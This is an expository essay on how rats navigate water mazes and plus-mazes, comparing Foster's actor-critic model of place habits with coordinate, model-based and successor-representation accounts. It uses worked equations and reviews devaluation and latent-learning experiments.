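This is the strength of the rat's preference for direction *j* at position *p*. The model turns the preferences into probabilities and picks a direction at random according to them:

*P*(*a*ⱼ) = exp(2*a*ⱼ) / Σ exp(2*a*ₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all eight directions. If the preferences are equal, each direction has a probability of one in eight. A stronger preference makes a direction more likely but never certain, so the simulated rat keeps exploring a little.

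The same prediction error trains the actor:

Δ*q*ⱼᵢ ∝ δ *f*ᵢ(*p*) *g*ⱼ

The factor *g*ⱼ assigns credit or blame to the direction the rat took. In the 1997 model, it follows a bell curve centred on the rat's heading, so the preferences for neighbouring directions also change. A simpler version sets it to 1 for the chosen direction and 0 for all the others. Suppose the rat swims west to a place of higher value, say from 0.50 to 0.60. The error is 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50, or about 0.09, so the rat's preference for west at the starting place grows a little, even though the platform may still be far away.

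Tessereau, O'Dea and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning approaches to hippocampus-dependent flexible spatial navigation*, explain why γ and σ both need intermediate values. If γ were 0, only the place immediately before the platform would gain any value, and the rat would have no guidance elsewhere in the pool. If γ were 1, all locations would end up with the same value and the slope would disappear. With very narrow place cells, the rat would have to learn each spot separately. Very wide ones would be active in places that need opposite movements. For example, the same cells would be active just north of the platform, where the rat should swim south, and just south of it, where the rat should swim north, so learning either movement would undo learning of the other.

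The choice rule contains the preferences *a*ⱼ but not the value *V*. The critic affects behaviour only by changing the actor's weights, so if someone removed the critic after training and stopped all learning, the simulated rat would choose directions exactly as before. Its choices depend on its location and the weights it learned from past reward.

### What the model reproduced

In Foster and colleagues' comparison, eight real rats took nearly the shortest paths to a fixed platform after about ten trials from random starting points. The simulated rat, swimming at 20 centimetres a second, matched their learning curve very closely. No mathematical proof guarantees that this kind of learning will settle on a good solution, but it always did in the simulations of this task. When Tessereau and colleagues ran the actor-critic again, its time to reach the platform was almost at its minimum after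 the fifth trial.

The model achieved this without a map. It uses the activity of the place cells but never computes the distance or direction between two places, and it needs no information about where a cell's preferred location lies or how large its region is. Foster and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus may be "fundamentally necessary without embodying a map". So the fact that rats need the hippocampus for normal performance in the pool does not establish that they find the platform with a cognitive map. The hippocampus might only supply the rat's location to a system that learns habits.

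The model assumes that the rat can recognise where it is and has a sense of direction that stays fixed relative to the room. Its value function also contains something like distance to the platform. Someone who holds that place cells are themselves a map could object that the model already includes one. However, the value function covers only one destination and, unlike O'Keefe and Nadel's map, cannot be used to plan a route to another.

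The difference shows when the platform is moved. When Tessereau and colleagues moved the goal on the twentieth trial, the simulated rat took a very long time to adapt. *A model of hippocampally dependent navigation, using the temporal difference learning rule* (Foster, 2000), the fuller journal paper on the model, also describes the actor-critic's learning as inflexible to changes in the platform's location. All the rat's learned preferences still point to the old location, and it has to unlearn them one region at a time.

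Real rats abandon an old platform position faster than the simulated rat did, so Foster and colleagues reset the value and action weights whenever the simulated rat reached a platform that had just moved. They acknowledged that this was a simplification. To reproduce how experienced rats learn a new position in a single trial, they also had to add a second component that learns coordinates.

The actor-critic therefore doesn't explain everything rats do in the pool, but it is a good account of how they might learn to reach one fixed platform. Its matching learning curve shows only that the mechanism is fast enough, not that rats use it, since several earlier models had also simulated the fixed-platform task. The match does show that an efficient swim to a hidden platform from different starting points is weak evidence for a map or an expectation.

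### Place responses in a chain

Khamassi and Humphries classify Foster's model as an example of the place-recognition-triggered response, a category from a 1997 taxonomy of navigation strategies by Trullier and colleagues. An animal using this strategy recognises a place and makes the movement it has learned there. That movement takes it to another place it recognises, which triggers another movement. The animal can follow a long and efficient route this way without representing the route as a whole or where it ends.

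The chain of places and responses can be robust. If a current pushes a swimming rat off course into a different part of the pool, the direction it has learned for that part still leads it towards the platform. An observer could easily mistake this correction for persistence towards a goal. But the correction works only where the rat has already learned a direction. If the goal moves, the rat has to learn the chain again, which is why Trullier and colleagues emphasised the strategy's inflexibility.

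There is some evidence that the brain could support such a strategy. If habits depend on the outer, or dorsolateral, part of the striatum, as many researchers believe, then a place can trigger a habit only if information about place is available there. Khamassi and Humphries cite recordings by Schmitzer-Torbert and Redish in which dorsolateral activity correlated with the rat's position when the task required knowledge of spatial relationships, but not during a non-spatial task. These correlations count against the assumption that a habit system receives only cues from the rat's own body or from single objects, although they do not show that the signals trigger movements.

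### The choice at the junction

The plus-maze reduces the chain to one important link. Take a rat that has learned to run from the south arm to food in the west arm, and suppose that at the junction its preference for west is 1 and its preference for east is 0. If the experimenter has closed the arm ahead, so that only these two directions are available, the choice rule gives

*P*(west) = exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)] = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

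The experimenter now starts the rat from the north arm, where it has never practised. The place cells active in that arm have no useful movement preferences attached to them, but the walls lead the rat to the junction anyway. There the familiar place cells become active, and the rat goes west with a probability of 0.88. A rat that had to work out a new route would do no better. In an open pool, by contrast, a rat released in an unfamiliar region would have to wander until it reached a part it recognised.

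Next, suppose the experimenter pairs the food with illness in the rat's home cage and then returns the rat to the maze, which now contains no food. Both learning rules multiply the prediction error by *f*ᵢ(*p*), the activity of place cell *i* at the rat's current position. The cells that represent the junction are silent in the home cage, so their *f*ᵢ(*p*) is zero and their weights cannot change, however ill the rat becomes. The rat therefore still goes west with a probability of 0.88 on its first run back in the maze.

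The missing food takes surprisingly long to alter this figure. In a simplified case, the rat makes only two moves, from the junction to the end of the west arm and from there to the food cup. Before the test, the value of the arm's end is 1 and the value of the junction is 0.99. On the first unrewarded run, the move from the junction to the arm's end produces no error, because 0.99 × 1 − 0.99 = 0. The move to the empty cup produces an error of −1. If each error changes a weight by a tenth of the error's size, the value of the arm's end falls to 0.9 while the preference at the junction stays the same.

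On the second run, the rat again chooses west with a probability of 0.88. This time, moving west from the junction leads to a place of lower value, so the preference for west falls from 1 to about 0.99. If the rat went west on every run, the probability of choosing west would still be 0.81 after ten runs without food.

A rat whose food had kept its value would show the same slow decline, because it too would find the cup empty. The model therefore predicts no difference between the two rats at any point in the unrewarded test, whereas a goal-directed rat should differ from its control on the first run.

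Hull's theory raises a complication that the actor-critic leaves out. If illness or a full stomach reduced the rat's general motivation, the rat might act on all its preferences less consistently. We could represent this by lowering the multiplier in the choice rule from 2 to 0.5. The probability of choosing west would then fall from 0.88 to 0.62, even if the weights stayed the same and the rat did not know what was in the west arm. An experimenter who saw only this drop could mistake it for goal-directed behaviour. The comparison that Adams and Dickinson used in their lever experiment guards against this mistake.

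### The frame of the stimulus and the frame of the action

The rat in this example passes the opposite-start probe because it has learned to "go west". If it had learned to "turn left" instead, it would fail, even though the stimulus would still be a place it recognised by allocentric cues.

A habit therefore has two frames of reference, one for the stimulus and one for the action. The stimulus does not have to be allocentric. A rat might recognise the junction only by feeling the walls end on both sides, which it could do without knowing where it is in the room.

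| What triggers the movement | Learned movement | Probe from the north |
|---|---|---|
| The junction's location in the room | Go west | Goes west |
| The junction's location in the room | Turn left | Goes east |
| The feel of the walls ending | Go west | Goes west |
| The feel of the walls ending | Turn left | Goes east |

The result of the probe depends only on the learned movement, so a rat may enter the east arm even if it recognised the junction's location, or the west arm even if it did not. The second possibility is a serious one because Whyte found that rats often follow a direction when someone moves the maze.

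The water maze gives better evidence that a place is the stimulus. Swimming west brings a rat to the platform only from the east side, so a rat that starts at random points needs different directions in different places. The full actor-critic stores such directions. Because they converge on the platform from all sides, its behaviour can look very much like navigation to a location in a map, even though nothing in the model represents the platform as a destination.

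Training from one fixed start leaves the rat with far fewer preferences. If an experimenter slides the plus-maze west until its east arm ends where the food used to be, the new junction lies in a part of the room the rat has never visited. A rat with only place habits has no preference there and should choose at random, whereas a rat with a map should turn east. Sliding the maze can therefore distinguish place habits from map use, which the usual probe cannot do, although a confused rat should also choose at random.

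Foster's model also idealises place cells by making their firing, *f*ᵢ(*p*), depend on the rat's position but not its direction of travel. Some real place cells fire differently depending on which way the animal is moving, especially along narrow paths such as the arms of a maze. This matters for the opposite-start probe because the rat reaches the junction from a direction it has never travelled before. If only half of its preference for west came from cells that fire in both directions, that preference would be 0.5 on the probe, and the probability of going west would fall to 0.73. If none of it did, the rat would choose at random.

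A place habit does not guarantee a westward choice. A rat could form a strong habit in training and fail to show it on the probe because the junction no longer produced the same pattern of firing. The problem is smaller in the pool because random starts take the rat through the same region in many directions, and reward can separately train the cells that fire for each direction.

Place cells respond to more than position. Khamassi and Humphries note that an object in the room or the colour of the walls can alter their firing, and they cite an experiment in which changing the rewarded arm of a plus-maze did so too. A rat that stops making its usual choice after such a change may have lost the stimulus for its habit. This does not affect the prediction for a devaluation test as long as the maze and the room stay the same, but it is a reason for caution about tests that move the food or alter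 the surroundings.

### Habits that store values and habits that do not

It may seem odd to call the actor-critic's behaviour habitual, because its critic stores a value for every place, an estimate of future reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, contrast the model-free account of habits, in which expected future value usually guides the choice, with the traditional view that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly. On their account, a true habit is value-free and becomes stronger because the animal repeats it.

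A simple rule could produce this effect at the junction. Suppose each movement has a separate strength at each place. Each time the rat makes a movement at the junction, the strength of that movement there rises a tenth of the way to 1, and the strength of every other movement there falls a tenth of the way to 0. After twenty westward runs in a row, the strength of "go west" would have risen from 0 to 0.88, and with further runs it would approach 1. Because the rule doesn't include reward, repetition would strengthen a wrong turn just as readily, so some other process, such as a goal-directed choice or a learned value, would have to produce the first westward runs.

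A book chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues traces this idea back a long way and counts Hull among those who thought of habits in this way. That is only partly true of Hull, because in his theory repetition strengthens a link only when it is rewarded. But the finished link contains no estimate of reward, so in that respect Hull's habits are value-free too, even though reward builds them.

The actor in Foster's model is close to this, because it chooses using only its preferences, which are not predictions of reward. A learner that chooses by comparing stored values *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a clearer case of a habit based on values. The two would be hard to tell apart by watching a trained rat make a single choice.

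A stored value or preference has a different effect from a repetition habit when the rat keeps running without reward. In the worked example, ten unrewarded runs to the west lowered the probability of going west from 0.88 to 0.81, because each run reduced the stored value or preference. Under the repetition rule, the same ten runs would strengthen the habit of going west unless it was already at full strength, in which case the probability would stay at 0.88 under the same choice rule. Real animals eventually stop responding when food no longer arrives, so an account based on repetition also needs some other process to make the rat try something else.

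Amitai Shenhav explained the practical difference between value-based and value-free habits in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). If habits depend on values, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them, but if they are value-free, the animal has to relearn the behaviour itself. In a maze, however, the actor-critic stores values for places rather than for the food, and these change only when the rat visits the places and experiences what follows. Relearning the food's value elsewhere, for example through illness in the home cage, would therefore leave the rat's choice at the junction unchanged, as with a repetition habit. The distinction matters for how behaviour changes over many runs, but not for the first choice after devaluation.

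The critic and the repetition rule also lack any representation of the particular outcome. Suppose a rat has found food pellets in the west arm and an equally good sugar solution in the east arm. The critic would assign the same value to the end of each arm, and that value would not indicate which food had produced it. If the experimenter then made the pellets disgusting, the model would have no basis for preferring the east arm. The repetition rule would have even less information, since it never recorded that either arm contained a reward. A rat that remembered which food was in which arm could change its preference on the next run.

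The critic predicts an amount of reward, based on how earlier runs turned out. It could be said to expect something, because it produces a negative error when the cup is empty. But its prediction would be the same whether the missing reward was a pellet, a drop of sugar solution or a platform to climb onto, and it would remain just as high if the rat no longer wanted any of them.

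## What makes a place choice goal-directed

A rat with only a place habit can swim to a platform without any memory of where the platform is. A goal-directed rat has to know what it will find at a location, how much it wants that now, and which movement will take it there. A rat could have some of this knowledge without the rest, and each kind helps it cope with a different kind of change. The simplest addition to a place habit is a memory of the platform's location.

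### A remembered location

Experienced rats can learn a new platform position in a single trial, which the actor-critic cannot do. Researchers study this with the delayed-matching-to-place task, in which they move the hidden platform every day and usually give the rat four trials at each position. Foster and colleagues reported results from 62 rats over nine days. On the first few days, the rats got faster gradually over the four trials. On later days, they still had to search for the platform on the first trial, but on the second they reached it almost as quickly as they ever would.

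A rat might reach the platform faster only because it has become better at searching, so a faster swim does not prove that it remembers the location. Tessereau and colleagues describe a more direct measure, which Bast and colleagues used in 2009. Bast's team removed the platform on the second trial and compared the time each rat spent in eight equal zones, one of them centred on that day's platform position. The rats spent markedly more time in the correct zone than the 12.5 per cent expected from random searching. da Silva, Bast and Morris (2014), in *Spatial memory*, found that this one-trial memory fades over a day. They could detect it consistently after six hours but not reliably after 24. Yet Foster and colleagues noted that rats start each day by heading for the previous day's position, even though the platform is never there. This may be because four trials leave a longer-lasting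 memory than one.

To explain one-trial learning, Foster and colleagues added a system of coordinates to the actor-critic. Every position *p* in the pool has an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and each is a weighted sum of the activities *f*ᵢ(*p*) of the place cells:

*x*(*p*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*)

*y*(*p*) = Σ *v*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*)

All the weights start at zero, so at first every position has the same coordinates. The simulated rat corrects them by sensing its own movement, and it needs no reward to do so. Suppose it senses that it has swum 10 centimetres east, but the *x* coordinates of its start and end positions differ by only 6. The weights then change to reduce the 4-centimetre discrepancy, and places that the rat passed through shortly before receive part of the correction. After many swims, the coordinates of different parts of the pool agree with one another, even though the rat starts each trial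 from a different place.

When the rat finds the platform, it stores the platform's coordinates in short-term memory. On later trials it subtracts its current coordinates from the stored ones. If it remembers the platform at (10, 50) and is now at (−20, 10), the difference is (30, 40), so the platform is 50 centimetres away, somewhat north of north-east. When the experimenter moves the platform, the rat has to replace only the two stored numbers, whereas the actor-critic would have to relearn a direction for every part of the pool.

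The computed direction competes with the eight fixed directions of the actor-critic as a ninth option. A single weight determines how strongly the simulated rat prefers this option, and the weight grows when following the computed direction turns out better than the critic estimated. Early in training the coordinates are inaccurate and the weight is low, so the rat learns gradually. After several days it relies on its coordinates and begins to learn in one trial, as real rats do.

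This model contains more spatial information than a place habit, because it represents the platform's location and can compute a course there from many positions. But the stored coordinates don't indicate what is at the location, and would be the same for a platform, a pellet or a drop of sugar solution. The weight that makes the rat follow them is also model-free, since it depends on how well following them has worked before. If the experimenter put pellets at the stored location and then paired pellets with illness in the rat's home cage, neither the coordinates nor the weight would change, so the rat would still set off for that location on its next run. A rat could therefore learn a new destination in one trial and still go there out of habit.

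Coordinates also contain no information about obstacles. Foster and colleagues acknowledged that their system would fail if there were a barrier in the pool, because the straight line to the platform might run through it.

In *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking*, Dollé, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2018) explained the same data differently. Their simulated rat learns which places are next to one another, stores these connections as a graph, and follows the shortest path through the graph to the remembered platform. With this planning component, the simulated rat improved quickly within each day's four trials. When the modellers replaced planning with a model-free place strategy, the improvement largely disappeared. They argue that rats need a model-based strategy to adapt this fast when the platform moves.

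That conclusion seems too strong, because Foster and colleagues' coordinate model produces one-trial learning without any record of which places connect. Both successful models store a memory of the destination separately from the learned movements. The delayed-matching task is therefore good evidence for such a memory, but it can't establish that the rat plans a route, or that it would stop going if it no longer wanted what was there.

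### Knowing what is at a place

A rat could also associate a place with the thing it has found there. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, whatever the animal does. If the view beyond the west arm of a plus-maze has always accompanied food pellets, the view may come to remind the rat of pellets. Animals tend to approach stimuli that signal food, so the rat may run towards the view. Psychologists call this Pavlovian approach, and it can happen even if reward has not strengthened the running.

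Pavlovian approach can take a rat to the west arm from either side of the junction. It can also be sensitive to devaluation. Suppose the rat becomes ill after eating pellets in its home cage. The view to the west still reminds it of pellets, but it now finds them disgusting, so the view no longer attracts it. The rat stops favouring the west arm on its first run back in the maze, just as a goal-directed rat would.

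This works only if the view reminds the rat of pellets in particular. If the view had merely become attractive, it would stay attractive even after the rat stopped wanting pellets, just as the critic's stored value would stay the same.

A rat whose approach is Pavlovian knows that the view goes with pellets, and it tends to approach things that go with food. It need not know that running west gets it the pellets. Its approach therefore meets only half of the definition of goal-directed action, because it depends on the outcome's current value but not on knowledge of what the action produces.

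A contingency test could separate goal-directed choice from Pavlovian approach. An experimenter could deliver pellets at the end of the west arm only on trials when the rat does not run towards it. A rat that knows what its movements produce should learn not to run there. A rat driven by Pavlovian approach would keep running there, even though each run lost it the pellets, because the view to the west would still sometimes be paired with them. Without such a test, a fall in place choices after devaluation could come from either process.

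### Carrying a rat to the goal

If a rat can associate surroundings with what it finds there, it should be able to learn where a goal is without making its own way there. An account based on place habits predicts no learning in this case, because the rat makes no movement for reward to strengthen.

*Preexposure effects in spatial learning* (Prados and Redhead, 2002) reviews two early experiments of this kind. In 1956 McNamara, Long and Wike let one group of rats run to food in a T-maze and carried another group to it in a basket. When both groups later ran the maze without food, the rats that had been carried chose the correct arm as well as those that had run. In 1973 Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around a large outdoor enclosure and let it watch him hide food in 18 places. After its release, the chimpanzee found an average of 12.5 pieces per trial, running straight from one hiding place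 to the next. Chimpanzees that had not watched found an average of 0.21 pieces.

The chimpanzee had never walked to these hiding places and found food there, so it can hardly have been repeating movements that had been rewarded. It seems to have remembered where the food was. But it already knew the enclosure well, and it had seen much of it again while Menzel carried it. Experiments in water have tested how much a rat can learn from the goal alone.

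In *The Role of the Hippocampus in Passive and Active Spatial Learning*, Kosaki, Lin and colleagues (2014) placed rats on a hidden platform in one corner of a square pool with three white walls and one black one. A curtain hid the room, and the experimenters turned the pool between trials so that only the walls identified the corner. Each rat had 31 trials of 30 seconds on the platform. The experimenters excluded any rat that fell off and swam. They then took the platform away and gave the rats a one-minute swim, their first in the square pool.

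Eleven rats had a sham operation, which left the hippocampus intact, and they spent significantly more time in the correct corner than in the others. Eight rats with damage to the hippocampus showed no clear preference for that corner. Both groups then practised swimming to the platform, and after four sessions both preferred the correct corner.

Because rats tend to prefer dark corners and the correct corner had a black wall, Kosaki and colleagues repeated the experiment with two white walls and two striped ones, and analysed the results from 45 rats. Again, intact rats preferred the corner where they had stood on the platform, and rats with hippocampal damage did not. The result was the same whether the corner had one striped wall or two.

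On their interpretation, the intact rats had associated the walls with the platform. The damaged rats could not form this association by standing on the platform, but once allowed to swim, they could learn to make particular movements in response to the walls. A further experiment complicates this division. Rats with hippocampal damage failed to learn even by swimming when the platforms lay next to long panels and not short ones, apparently because they could not tell the lengths apart.

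The intact rats' performance is hard to explain as a place habit, since they had never swum towards the correct corner before the test. It may also reflect the value the platform had for them. During training the platform had never rescued them from the water in that pool. They first had an urgent reason to look for it at the test, and they searched in the correct corner straight away. That would make sense if they remembered where the platform was and wanted it once they were in the water. However, the rats had faced that corner while they stood on the platform, and they may simply have approached the most familiar sight in an alarming situation. The experiment cannot rule this out because it did not include a group for which the platform had lost its value.

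The result differs when rats can see distant landmarks. Poulter, Austen and colleagues (2019), in *En route to delineating hippocampal roles in spatial learning*, used the usual round pool and left the room in view. They first taught 25 rats, 13 with hippocampal damage and 12 with sham operations, to swim to a visible platform in another pool. About half of each group then swam to a hidden platform in the round pool. The experimenters carried the other rats to it by hand, just above the water, starting from a different point on the edge each time. Training lasted 14 sessions of four trials, or 56 placements for each carried rat. On the final test, the experimenters removed the platform and compared the time each rat spent around the platform's old position with the time in the matching area on the opposite side of the pool.

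The six intact rats that had swum to the platform searched in the correct area. The six intact rats that the experimenters had carried searched there no more than in the opposite area. Surprisingly, the seven carried rats with hippocampal damage spent more time in the correct area, though their preference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046) and much weaker than that of rats that had learned by swimming.

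Poulter and colleagues suspected that the journey to the platform was confusing the intact rats. A rat normally combines what it sees with the feel of its own movement, but a rat being carried sees the room go by without moving itself. The hippocampus might then build a faulty map that competes with what the rat learns on the platform. In a second experiment with 30 intact rats, the experimenters carried ten to the platform in a light-tight box so that they could not see the journey. These rats learned the location (*p* = 0.017), while ten carried in the open did not. Another ten also failed despite having four 30-second swims without the platform during training, so unfamiliarity with swimming in the pool does not explain the failure.

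This could explain why Kosaki and colleagues succeeded, since their curtain hid the room and the relevant walls were right next to the platform. Rats can apparently learn where something is by being there, but much more easily when the landmarks are close. The evidence that intact rats failed seems stronger than the evidence that damaged rats succeeded, since the failure appeared in three separate groups and the evidence of success comes from seven animals.

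Foster and colleagues predicted in 1997 that once a rat had learned coordinates for a pool, placing it on the platform in a new position would be enough for it to find the platform again, though the experimenter might first have to put it in a bucket of cold water to make the platform welcome. Most of the carried rats in the 2019 study had never swum in the round pool, so they would have had no coordinates for it. The group with four short swims is closer to a fair test, and its failure counts somewhat against the prediction, although two minutes of swimming may not have been enough to learn the coordinates.

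### Learning before there is a reward

Placing rats on a platform is one way to study latent learning, which is learning that an animal does not show until it has a reason to use it. Blodgett reported it in 1929. As Prados and Redhead recount, he ran one group of rats through a maze with food at the end every day, and another group without food for the first six days. The second group kept making many wrong turns until it found food on the seventh day. Over the next two days, its errors fell to the level that the first group had reached after seven rewarded days. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze even on the days without food.

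Nicholas Mackintosh pointed out in 1974 that the early trials included some reward. The experimenter took the rats out of the maze when they reached the end, and a rat that entered a blind alley had to turn round in a narrow space. Both could have strengthened the correct turns. The rats had also practised those turns, so the experiment cannot show whether they had learned about the maze or only learned a set of movements that they had little reason to make quickly or accurately.

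Keith and McVety (1988) tried to test whether rats could learn a location without practising the route to it. They first trained rats to search for a hidden platform in a water maze, then moved them to another pool in a different room. Before the first swim there, one group viewed the new room from the platform, another viewed it from the opposite quadrant, and a third did not view it at all. The rats that had been on the platform found it fastest, followed by those that had been in the opposite quadrant. Keith and McVety concluded that rats can learn a location independently of the movements they will use to get there.

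The important comparison is between the first two groups. Both had seen the room, so general familiarity cannot explain the difference between them. Rewarded movements cannot explain it either, because neither group had swum in the new pool. The rats had learned in the first room that a platform means escape and in the second where the platform was, and they seem to have combined the two.

Other researchers doubted that this amounted to a map. Chew, Sutherland and Whishaw replied in 1989 that the rats had improved but were far less accurate than one would expect if their knowledge did not depend on movement. In 1991 Whishaw repeated the experiment and again found that placement helped. But rats that had swum to the platform once did better than rats that had only been placed on it, and rats that had done both did best. Jacobs, Zaborowski and Whishaw reported that placement worked, then retracted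 the claim in the same year after seven similar experiments had failed.

Standing on the platform might help a rat find it later, even if the rat doesn't learn a map. If it remembered the view from there, it could swim around until the room looked the same. It would find the platform sooner than a rat that had never seen the view, but not by a direct route, which fits Whishaw's results quite well. On this account, the rat knows what its destination looks like but has to learn by swimming how to get there.

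An experiment by Sutherland and colleagues (1987) supports this. They put a barrier across the pool during training so that some rats could swim only in the half that contained the platform. They then removed the barrier and started these rats from the other half. The rats took longer to find the platform than rats that had always had the whole pool. Rats that had spent time in the other half and seen the room from there, but had never been able to swim from it to the platform, also did badly.

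Prados and Redhead take such results as evidence for associations and against cognitive maps in the traditional sense. They describe spatial learning as linking the view from the goal with the views that a rat sees as it moves around. The results count against a map that an animal completes all at once by looking, more than against planning, because a model-based learner also needs a record of which view follows which movement in order to plan. Both the coordinates of Foster and colleagues and the graph of Dollé and colleagues would probably work poorly in a pool divided in two, because a simulated rat learns how places relate by moving between them.

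### Predicting where an action leads

Written out, the rule by which a model-based learner values an action from its transition probabilities *T* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

The sum runs over every state that could follow, so an action's value is the average value of the places it might lead to, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a rat at the junction of the plus-maze knows that going west always leads to the end of the west arm and going east to the end of the east arm. It expects pellets in the west, worth 1 to a hungry rat, and nothing in the east, so *Q*(west) is 1 and *Q*(east) is 0. With the same choice rule as before, the rat goes west with probability 0.88, the same as the rat with a place habit.

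The experimenter now makes the pellets worthless to the rat in its home cage. *T* does not change, because west still leads to the same place. But the rat now gives that place a value of 0, so *Q*(west) is 0 as well, and

*P*(west) = exp(2 × 0) / [exp(2 × 0) + exp(2 × 0)] = 1 / 2 = 0.5

This happens on the first run, before the rat can discover anything new in the maze. A place habit would not change. If illness had made the pellets disgusting and not just worthless, their value might be −1, and the model-based rat would go west with a probability of 0.12.

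Predicting where an action leads is not enough to produce this change. If *V* were the critic's stored value, illness at home would leave it at 1, and a rat that correctly predicted where each turn led would still go west. The value has to depend on which food the rat expects to find and how much it wants that food now. So a goal-directed place choice needs the link from place to outcome as well as the link from action to place.

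The same formula describes a goal-directed response if *a* is "turn left" instead of "go west".

An experiment by Henry Gleitman, which Tolman described in 1949, comes close to the example at the junction. Prados and Redhead report that Gleitman gave hungry rats equal amounts of food in two distinctive boxes at the ends of a T-maze. The rats could not see the boxes from the choice point. He then moved the boxes to another room, put the rats directly into each, and shocked them in one. Back in the maze, almost 90 per cent of the rats avoided the arm that had led to the box where they had been shocked.

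A habit formed in the maze cannot explain this, because both turns had led to food and the rats had made neither turn since the shock. They must have known something about which arm led to which box, but they did not have to represent the turn as an action with a consequence. Prados and Redhead suggest a chain of associations, in which the sight of an arm reminds the rat of a box and the box reminds it of the shock. Pavlovian avoidance of that arm would then be enough to explain the choice. Gleitman also changed the value of a place, not of the food, so his result does not show that rats would avoid an arm because they no longer wanted the food there.

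Tessereau and colleagues describe a two-step choice task that gives more direct evidence that animals use knowledge of what their choices lead to. Suppose option A usually leads to room 1 and rarely to room 2, while option B does the reverse. An animal chooses A but ends up in room 2, where it finds a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the better way to reach room 2. Both people and animals show signs of both kinds of learning. In a navigation study with people, Anggraini and colleagues (2018) found that participants took shorter routes but longer to decide when their behaviour matched the model-based learner. This fits the idea that planning takes time, and an animal may not plan every time it reaches a junction.

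### Storing where a choice usually ends

There is a way to respond to devaluation without working through each step of a route. A learner can store, for every choice at every place, how often it expects to visit each other place afterwards. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the successor representation. If *M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the expected number of later visits to *s′*, usually with distant visits counting for less, and *R*(*s′*) is what the learner would now gain from being at *s′*, then

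*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*)

The learner builds *M* from experience by a rule much like the critic's, except that it predicts visits to places instead of reward. Because *M* is separate from the rewards, a change in reward takes effect at once. At the junction, *M* records that going west leads to one visit to the west food box. When the pellets lose their value, *R* for the box falls from 1 to 0, *Q*(west) falls with it, and the rat chooses west with a probability of 0.5, as the model-based rat does. This again assumes that the rat remembers which food is in the box.

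The difference appears when the route changes. Suppose the pellets keep their value, but the experimenter blocks the west arm before the food box and opens a tunnel to the box from the end of the east arm. The rat explores these changes from the far ends of the arms, without passing through the junction. When a model-based rat returns to the junction, it can combine the new information to predict that west leads to a barrier and east leads through the tunnel to food, so it goes west with a probability of 0.12. A rat with a successor representation still relies on the predictions it stored for the junction during earlier runs, so it goes west with a probability of 0.88.

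A rat that relied on learned predictions of its future visits would correct itself slowly. If each error changes a prediction by a tenth, one run into the blocked arm would lower the expected number of visits to the food box from 1 to 0.9, and the probability of going west would fall only to 0.86. A rat that followed stored coordinates would also keep going west, but because the food box would still lie in that direction.

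Whether the successor representation counts as goal-directed depends on how strictly we define knowing that an action produces an outcome. A rat using it chooses according to where each choice has led before and how much it wants what is there. But its knowledge summarises past journeys, so it can keep choosing an arm after learning that the arm is blocked. Neither devaluing the food nor Gleitman's procedure would reveal this weakness, because both change the value of a place without changing the routes to it.

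## Devaluation experiments in mazes

Few experimenters have tested whether devaluing the food changes which way a rat goes on its first run back in the maze. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) looked for earlier work that used modern methods of devaluing food and discussed two experiments, one by Sage and Knowlton in a radial maze and one by De Leonibus and colleagues in a plus-maze. The two experiments that Kosaki and colleagues ran themselves are the strongest evidence so far that place choices are goal-directed. But only some of this work found that animals chose differently after the food lost its value. In the rest, they made the same choices more slowly, which is harder to interpret.

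### Slower runs in the radial maze

Sage and Knowlton (2000) trained rats on one of two tasks in an eight-arm maze. In the win-stay task, lights marked the four correct arms, which changed at random from trial to trial. The win-shift task had no lights. The rat first visited four arms that contained food and then had to choose the other four, so it had to remember where it had been. *Place vs. Response Learning* classes the win-stay task as stimulus-response learning, because a rat can solve it by approaching lights. It classes the win-shift task as place learning, because the rat can tell the arms apart only by landmarks outside the maze.

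After training, Sage and Knowlton devalued the food. Kosaki and colleagues report that the rats remained as accurate as before in both tasks but took longer to choose in the win-shift task. In the win-stay task, they took longer if they were still early in training, but not after extended training. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that runs guided by memory for places are goal-directed, and that approaching a light starts out goal-directed and later becomes independent of the food's value.

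The rats' accuracy could have stayed the same even if they had stopped caring about the food. Rats tend to prefer places they have not just visited, even when no food is involved, so they could still have avoided the arms they had already entered. The longer delays show that the food's value affected how readily the rats ran, but not that it affected where they went.

A place habit also cannot form in the win-shift task, because each arm is correct on some trials and wrong on others, so reward never consistently follows the same movement at the same place. Sage and Knowlton's result therefore concerns memory for recent visits, and it provides little evidence about a rat that has found food in one arm on every trial for weeks.

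In a doctoral thesis by Babb (2006), devaluation changed rats' choice of place. On each trial in her radial maze, one randomly chosen arm provided chocolate, and the rats returned to that arm more often after a long interval than after a short one. She then paired chocolate with illness outside the regular tests, and on later trials with long intervals the rats avoided the arm that had provided it. Because the arm varied, they must have remembered what they had found there on that trial. But a rat has to visit an arm once before it can return, so the rats may have encountered the chocolate there again after the illness and learned directly to avoid that arm. The same problem applies to the plus-maze experiment by De Leonibus and colleagues.

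### A turn that depends on the value of the food

In *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, De Leonibus, Costantini and colleagues (2011) tested whether repeating a practised turn is always a habit. They concluded that whether the turn is a habit depends on how long the animals have trained.

Khamassi and Humphries describe the design in most detail. The animals always started from one arm and found food in another. One group trained for 26 days and another for 61 before an unrewarded probe from the arm opposite the usual start. Most animals in both groups repeated the turn they had made in training. The experimenters kept only these animals and divided them roughly in half. For five days, every animal had fifteen minutes of free access to the food pellets straight after its daily training. One half then received an injection of lithium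 chloride, which causes nausea, and developed an aversion to the pellets. The other half received harmless saline. The animals then had a second probe from the opposite arm.

Among animals trained for 26 days, significantly fewer of those with the aversion repeated the turn than of those without it. The aversion made no difference among those trained for 61 days. Taken at face value, these results mean that the turn was goal-directed after the shorter training and habitual after the longer, although it looked the same in both groups on the first probe.

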